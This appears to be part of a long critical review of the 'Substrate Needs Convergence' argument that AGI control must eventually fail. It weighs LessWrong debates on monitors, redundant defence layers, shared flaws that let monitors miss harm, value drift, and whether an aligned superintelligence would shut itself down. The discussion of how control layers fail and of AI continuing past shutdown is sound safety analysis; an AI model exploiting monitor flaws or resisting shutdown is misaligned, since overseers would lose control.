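### A formula for the dispute

The comments by WillPetillo include an attempt to put the dilemma into one expression:

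y = x^a − x^b

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, where positive values are good. The exponent *a* describes how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* describes how fast the area that needs controlling grows. Petillo assumes for simplicity that nobody misuses the AI.

| Capability (x) | Effect if a = 1, b = 2 | Effect if a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
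| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |

If the area needing control grows faster, the AI does some good while it is weak and more and more harm as it grows stronger. Swapping the exponents reverses the result. The dispute is therefore about which exponent is larger, which the formula does not show.

Petillo draws two premises from it. The first is that *b* is larger than *a*. The second is that an AI weak enough to be safe, with *x* below 1, would be too weak to avert disaster, for example by preventing people from building other AIs. Proposals for elaborate security systems challenge the first premise, and proposals for an AI to restrict its own activities challenge the second. He regards both premises as factual, but he isn't sure what would prove them, and he found the logic of some related writing on control theory too complex to follow.

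One reason to suspect that *b* is larger, which Petillo doesn't give, is that the number of pairs to watch grows much faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interact, and a hundred form 4,950. Engineers avoid much of this growth by building modules that interact through only a few channels, but that works less well if, as Ellen argues, the parts also affect one another through their physical surroundings.

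Even if *b* is larger, the turning point comes at *x* = 1 only because the formula has no constants. If control starts with a hundredfold advantage, the formula becomes y = 100x^a − x^b. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the effect turns negative at *x* = 100. With *b* = 1.1, it turns negative only at *x* = 10²⁰, which may be beyond anything anyone could build. SNC therefore holds only if there is a sizeable gap between the exponents or the control system starts with little advantage. The formula also leaves out time, so it can't describe an AI that is safe for fifty years and deadly after five hundred.

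### Would the same reasoning doom humanity?

In *Lenses of Control*, Petillo himself raises the objection that his argument seems to prove humans must destroy themselves even without AI. People can't foresee all the consequences of their actions either, and some of those consequences change what they want. Competition also rewards growth, and the planet is finite.

Petillo replies that dependence on the biosphere restrains people, because our bodies constantly need it to stay habitable. He admits that climate change and other problems are testing this balance, but considers them solvable. He argues that AI lacks this restraint because it has a different substrate, with needs that diverge from those of living things.

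Depending on something is a slow and unreliable safeguard against destroying it. Whole towns in Newfoundland depended on cod, and the fishery still collapsed in 1992. But the collapse hurt people and forced the government to close the fishery, whereas a machine that didn't need fish would have had no such reason to stop. So Petillo has identified a real difference between people and AI, although it doesn't show that people are safe.

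Dakara answered that an ASI's values and security system would be anchors too. SNC would be both true and relevant only if our dependence on nature were stronger than the forces pushing us towards destruction, and the AI's anchors were weaker than the forces pushing it. Dakara found neither condition obvious. Perhaps shared values have protected humanity more than dependence has, or perhaps we are on course for disaster anyway. An AI could also make its own survival depend on ours, for instance through a mechanism that would shut it down if it became a danger to us.

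Petillo replied that SNC could be true even if people destroyed themselves first, though it would then be irrelevant. He conceded more about the AI's anchors, agreeing that values are an attractor and that the relative strength of these forces is a crux, which he wanted people to investigate rigorously. That is more cautious than the post, which says evolution is the stronger force. Dakara said they had reached a point of agreement.

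### A milder conclusion from similar premises

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, starts from a similar view of AGI but reaches a less drastic conclusion. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) describes any AGI as an "autonomous complex adaptive system" in a complex, changing world. Nobody could anticipate every situation it would meet, and its values could change as it learned. The qualities that make it useful, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning, would also allow it to deceive and do harm, and any "factory settings" for good behaviour could weaken over time.

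Minai concludes that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle. He thinks the best we can get is "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as with well-behaved people or trained animals. To achieve this, he recommends making AGI more like biological agents and teaching it values in stages from the beginning, as children learn them. He warns that even this could fail over time, and that we must either live with the risk or hope AGI never arrives.

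Minai's position paper supports Petillo on unpredictability and value drift, though it too offers arguments and no experiments. Minai doesn't claim that selection would push AGI towards expanding its hardware, or that extinction would follow, and he allows that the agents may be benevolent. He and Petillo also imagine different machines. Minai expects millions or billions of small, independent agents. Behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" may be good enough for a robot waiter, but it would be much less reassuring in a system that ran the world's heavy industry for a thousand years.

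### A permanent line

Petillo frames the policy question as where to draw the line between safe and unsafe AI. Alignment researchers who hold the super-optimizer view think a narrow range of superintelligent AI would be safe, and that we could reach it by aiming carefully. Techno-optimists think the safe range is much wider. SNC's defenders hold that every AI beyond some threshold of capability is unsafe.

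Most of Petillo's recommendations would be familiar to anyone in AI safety. He says developers shouldn't build what they don't understand, and they should have to prove that a system is safe rather than leave the public to prove that it is dangerous. People who think they have solved safety should ask others to check. Companies should treat safety as non-negotiable and look for profit within that limit, under rules enforced worldwide.

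Petillo disagrees with alignment researchers about where to spend time and money. Many of them value a slowdown because it gives them more time to build a safe AI. He thinks the main task is coordination, ultimately to set a permanent boundary that AI must never cross. He would loosen the working limits as scientists learn more precisely where the danger begins. But if SNC is right, no developer could ever meet the burden of proof for a self-sufficient AGI, so the rule would effectively ban it.

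Where the boundary lies depends on which of Petillo's definitions one uses. The post describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An AI could meet that standard long before it was self-sufficient, which would put the boundary much earlier.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill that would also draw a line, though not one based on SNC. The bill defines the systems it forbids mainly by whether they match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Developers of other advanced AI would need a new department's approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). According to Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), by early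 December the bill had not moved since going to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders planned to bring it back in January.

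## Can a control system keep pace with selection?

Most discussion of Petillo's posts took place in the comments under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* on LessWrong. One commenter suggested premise 5 was the main crux and asked others to vote on whether they agreed. Another agreed and asked for a link to the proof that Petillo's post had left out. Ellen also called premise 5 the main crux, so critics and defenders at least dispute the same step.

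In a separate discussion of research quality at AI Safety Camp, a commenter put the chance that Landry's writing was "crankery" above 90%, but admitted not understanding Ellen's summary of it. Ellen replied that Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument, and that even a 5% chance of its being right would matter because it could change what alignment researchers should work on. The second point is true, but it also applies to many obscure theories, so it doesn't help a busy reader choose which to study. Readers can still test premise 5 without mastering Landry's notation.

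### What counts as control

Dakara and Landry spent much of their exchange on what would count as "enough" alignment. Landry said that an aligned ASI could not prevent every important kind of harm that its own existence would cause. Dakara answered that almost nothing people build could meet that standard, so failing to meet it means little. Landry replied that a single mistake by something so powerful could end humanity.

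Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They say this requires four things:

- the ability to set goals and revise them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances the surroundings produce;
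- parts whose own goals fit the goals of the whole.

In these terms, premise 5 says that an AGI would lack the variety to keep its parts in line.

Chin and colleagues also treat control as a matter of degree and level. Someone can lose control of a minor goal and still achieve the major one. For example, a city with a burst water main can still keep most of its taps running. For SNC, the major goal is an Earth that people can live on, so premise 5 requires that the effects an AGI can't track make Earth unlivable for people.

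The same distinction weakens a short argument that Petillo gave Dakara. He wrote that an AI that learns is changing, an AI that changes is evolving, and an evolving AI cannot be predicted or controlled. The last step equates prediction with control. Sandberg separates the two in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 podcast episode *What Happens After Superintelligence?* He distinguishes a predictable system, whose actions you know in advance, from a reliable one, which you can trust without knowing exactly what it will do, as a child trusts good parents. SNC therefore has to show that an AGI could not be reliable.

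### Backups, layers and votes

One commenter who expected an ASI to outdo human engineers argued that a system can run well below its limits and use the spare resources for backups, so that errors cancel out. Ellen agreed that redundancy works in aircraft, but said that an aircraft's code isn't constantly changing. He argued that errors in an AGI will stay small only if nothing selects for them or the AI corrects them thoroughly and quickly.

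Landry replied with the example of Boeing. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Two earlier MAX crashes had already led to closer scrutiny. Landry imagined one worker distracted by a text message and another who skipped an inspection after a bad morning. He accepts that control procedures usually work and that more intelligence usually improves them, but he says failures happen where nobody thought to look. You can add more layers of control and still not know whether your model has left out something vital.

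The Boeing case gives Petillo only limited support. Nobody died, the regulator quickly grounded similar planes, and airlines found loose bolts on some of them. Selection also doesn't favor missing bolts, because a missing bolt doesn't lead to more planes being built that way. An inspection shortcut that saves a factory money would be a closer parallel to SNC, because managers elsewhere might copy it.

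Dakara proposed that an ASI could build a hundred layers of defence. If one malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it and the ASI would replace it, so evolution would have to break all of them at once. If a hundred weren't enough, it could build ten thousand. Dakara later added "protectors" to keep the AI's values fixed, "monitors" to watch the protectors and one another and vote on repairs, and "blackmailers" to shut the ASI down if it harmed people. In another version, the ASI consists of a hundred "shards" that must all agree before it acts. Only one shard learns anything new, and if it then proposes turning the universe into paperclips, the others delete and replace it.

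There is a mathematical basis for this kind of optimism. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute how John von Neumann answered people who thought a computer bigger than ENIAC, an early electronic machine, would always be broken because its valves failed so often. He proved that you can replace one logic gate with three and take the majority result. If each gate fails independently with probability *p*, and the vote itself never fails, the majority is wrong with probability

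3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Gates that fail 10% of the time therefore give a group that fails 2.8% of the time, and three such groups voting together fail about 0.23% of the time. But if each gate fails 60% of the time, the group fails about 65% of the time, so voting makes failure more likely. The threshold in this simple case is 50%, and it is lower if the voting parts can fail too. Sandberg expects something similar for AI and thinks we might cross the threshold in the next few years, though he doesn't think anyone knows where it is. He was discussing the reliability of AI in general, not SNC.

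These results depend on failures being independent. Suppose three layers of defence each miss a dangerous change 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that makes all three fail at once, the chance of missing the change rises to 1% + 99% × 0.1%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. With a hundred layers, the chance of unrelated failures all coinciding would be negligible, but the 1% chance of a flaw shared by every layer would remain.

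SNC's defenders have good reason to expect the layers to share flaws, because one ASI would design them all using the same idea of what matters. Ellen also argues that error correction selects for the errors it can't detect, because it removes the ones it can and leaves the rest to multiply.

Dakara suggested making the monitors different from one another, which should help. The internet, Sandberg's example of a reliable system, works partly because it contains many kinds of machine, none of which can rely on the others to work properly or send truthful information. Different monitors would still miss an effect that nobody has thought to measure, but any effect that threatened human survival would eventually change something easy to measure, such as the air or people's health. Monitors could detect those changes without identifying their causes. Success would then depend on whether the AI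 could still reverse the damage.

Ellen thinks correction would come too late. Checking a piece of code takes many times longer than running it, and the AI can't pause everything while it checks, because the checker runs on the same machinery. Harmful effects could spread into the world in the meantime. This is a serious problem if the catastrophe is fast, but a check that takes a month is quick enough if the catastrophe takes decades or centuries of selection.

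A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that an aligned AI could begin by designing a successor with enough error correction to keep its copies uncorrupted until the heat death of the universe. Ellen said the suggestion attributed a "magical quality" to error-correcting code. He told chasmani that such code doesn't catch higher-level problems.

Imperfect layers of defence can together make a very reliable system, though they don't guarantee safety. Premise 5 holds only if every possible arrangement of layers has a flaw shared by its layers that selection can exploit before anything repairs it. Landry gives reasons to worry about such flaws, but he doesn't show that they are unavoidable.

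### How long is "eventually"?

Another commenter accepted that a proof might exist, but guessed that it assumed infinite time, in which everything possible happens. The commenter thought control would fail on a timescale that matters only if the superintelligence were incompetent, devoting too little of its processing to watching for problems. Petillo replied that the arguments he was summarising don't assume infinite time, and that the AI would be "incompetent" only in the sense of failing at an impossible task.

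Landry told Dakara that the danger lay in the next few hundred years, which fits his estimate of less than 500. Ellen's long post gives the relevant period as decades to centuries.

Sandberg's estimate of waste heat makes a timescale of a few centuries believable if machine growth goes unchecked. He told the Future of Life Institute that if humanity used a hundred times as much energy as it does now, the waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about one degree, however clean the source. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use rises about tenfold each century, so it would reach that level in two hundred years. A third century of growth would bring roughly ten degrees of warming. But any competent control system would detect waste heat, so the estimate supports Landry's claim about speed but not his claim that control would fail.

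Dakara thought an aligned ASI should be judged against how long people would survive without one. If humanity would die out in 50 years without an ASI and in a trillion years with one, alignment would be "enough" in the sense that matters. Dakara compared an aligned ASI to a guardian angel, which can't foresee everything but still improves your chances. A bioterrorist, for example, would have to get past security designed by a superintelligence. Landry answered that greater power also makes each mistake more damaging. He compared an ASI trying to contain its own effects to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion. He assumed his conclusion by choosing a bomb, which has no means of restraining itself once it has gone off.

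How much "eventually" matters depends on how the risk changes over time. The figures below are illustrative, and each row starts with a 0.1% chance of permanently losing control in the first year.

| Risk in later years | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Falls to 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| Halves every year | Just under 0.2% | Just under 0.2% |

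In the middle row, control is certain to fail given infinite time, but the chance of failure is only about 1.4% after a million years. A proof that control must eventually fail could therefore be correct but have almost no practical importance. If the risk halves each year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 0.2%, even over infinite time.

Landry thinks the risk would rise. He says engineers usually make things safer as they learn more about them, but an ASI would keep learning too, so the number of important unknowns might never shrink. This may be right, but a changing technology can still become safer. Airliners have changed a lot since the 1950s, and their rate of fatal accidents has fallen enormously. Landry's better point is that nobody could learn from an extinction the way the aviation industry learned from crashes.

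### Would an aligned AI switch itself off?

If people can work out that SNC is true, an ASI presumably can too. One commenter compared such an ASI to a villager who loves his neighbours but has been bitten by a werewolf, and learns that at the next full moon he will turn into a monster and kill everyone. He can't be cured or caged. The commenter thought the villager would kill himself to save the village, and that a more capable man would also make sure no werewolf could bite anyone again. By this analogy, an ASI that cared about people would shut itself down before it became dangerous.

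Landry objected that the story assumes its conclusion, because protecting people means controlling what happens to them. He added that an ASI that found lasting alignment impossible might stop caring about people and pursue some other goal. The commenter replied that the villager doesn't stay aligned in the story, and that killing oneself doesn't break any law of control theory. Killing oneself takes only one decision, so the AI's good values would not have to last long. Petillo grants in his version of SNC that the AI starts out aligned, so the commenter had the stronger argument on this point.

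Ellen thought the two were using different notions of alignment. Builders might make an AI act consistently with specified goals in particular settings. The villager's alignment is much stronger, because his care for people guides what he does in any situation. Ellen doubted that an AI could have this second kind of alignment, and so wouldn't rely on an AI to shut itself down.

Petillo replied that an ASI still confined to a laboratory might only need to convince its operators that building ASI was a bad idea. If it was already running machinery around the world, he said, shutting down might make matters worse, because the components that were hardest to switch off would remain. Similarly, the Conficker worm, a piece of malicious software released in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. But the worm survived because people kept those computers running. Leftover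 parts of an AGI would wear out unless they included enough mines, power stations and chip factories to replace themselves.

Petillo also considered an ASI whose goal was to prevent anyone from building another. This might require a "pivotal act", a drastic step that permanently changes the world's situation. The ASI would then need to be deployed on a large scale, which would bring back the dilemma between power and safety in his formula.

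Dakara suggested that an ASI could spend 20 years giving humanity technology that would help people survive, and then destroy itself. To check that its values would last that long, it could have the best human hackers attack copies of its security system, and it could run 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each. The simulations would give limited reassurance, because an effect missing from the model would be missing from all 10,000. Still, 20 years is a short time for selection. In the earlier model of selection and removal, with 4% removal a month, a dangerous variant would grow in that time only from one part in a million to about seven parts in a million.

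Landry complained about the number of assumptions Dakara's plan needed, including that there would be only one ASI and that all its parts would agree to be destroyed. Dakara replied that the first ASI would stop others from being built, and that when a person jumps off a cliff, their arm doesn't stay behind. Dakara added that the monitors would already have removed any part that resisted. Landry called the claim that the first ASI would stop rivals a fairy tale. Dakara's plan is possible, but it relies on monitors whose reliability is in dispute.

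An ASI could also stay safe by refusing to automate some of the work needed to maintain it, so that it always depended on people. Petillo answered that somebody else would then build an AI without this restraint. But by his definition, an AI that depends on people isn't an AGI. The proposal therefore amounts to his main recommendation, never to build a self-sufficient system, and the problem of getting everyone to follow it remains.

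### The missing proof

In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Petillo reports the theory's claim that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle". Showing that such a system would be difficult or dangerous to build would not prove that it is impossible.

When the commenter asked for a link to the proof, Ellen warned that his answer would sound unsatisfying. He asked whether the commenter would recognise a proof if a mathematician covered a whiteboard with squiggles and called it one. He wanted people to understand the premises and how they correspond to reality before turning to the formal reasoning. He and Landry had done this with Linsefors and Sandberg over three long calls. In his experience, this usually fails unless people spend at least a fifth as much time understanding the argument as he spends explaining it to them.

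Ellen is right that a valid proof establishes nothing about the world if its premises are false. But long calls can't replace a written derivation that strangers can check. Ellen compares Landry's work with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also looked strange to experts at first. But Gödel published his proof in 1931, and other mathematicians could check it line by line without his help. Petillo says that someone else is working on the proof of SNC.

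Landry gave Dakara one mathematical argument, based on a result that no program can even approximately predict, in the general case and in a relevant time, whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property. He argued that an AGI is a general case because nobody can predict what it will learn, and that alignment is such a property. He concluded that no one could determine whether an AGI would stay aligned.

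This appears to be Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Suppose we had a perfect checker for some property, and that a program that runs forever without producing anything lacks this property. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like a program known to have the property. The new program has the property exactly when P stops. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

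The theorem is sound, but Landry's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but still allows proofs about particular ones. For example, it's easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and then stops will never print "goodbye". Researchers have also proved things about much more useful software. In 2009, they proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. An AI's designers can choose a program that is easier to prove things about, so they don't need to judge every possible program.

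Rice's theorem also doesn't support Landry's phrases "even approximately" and "in relevant time intervals". It allows a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell", as long as the answer is sometimes "can't tell". A cautious developer could run only the programs marked "safe". This wouldn't help if every AI capable enough to be useful were marked "can't tell", but the theorem doesn't settle whether that would happen.

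The best reply from SNC's defenders is that a self-modifying system in an open world isn't like seL4. It will rewrite itself in response to events that nobody can list in advance, and its safety also depends on air, water and human bodies, which are not part of its code. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will prove an AGI safe. But this argument relies on the difficulty of modelling the world and no longer uses Rice's theorem. Lacking a proof that a system is safe also doesn't prove that it will fail.

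Sandberg is wary of this kind of argument. He told the Future of Life Institute that critics have often declared some improvement in AI impossible, sometimes with a paper claiming to prove that AI can never stop making things up. He thinks such predictions have mostly held up badly, often because they were based on older systems. SNC's defenders are talking about machines that don't exist yet, so this record isn't evidence against SNC in particular.

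Designers could require the AI to prove, before modifying itself, that the change preserves its goals. Landry could fairly object that the proof would cover only the AI's model of the world, which might leave out something vital. Rice's theorem doesn't establish how much a model can safely leave out, because that depends on physics and biology.
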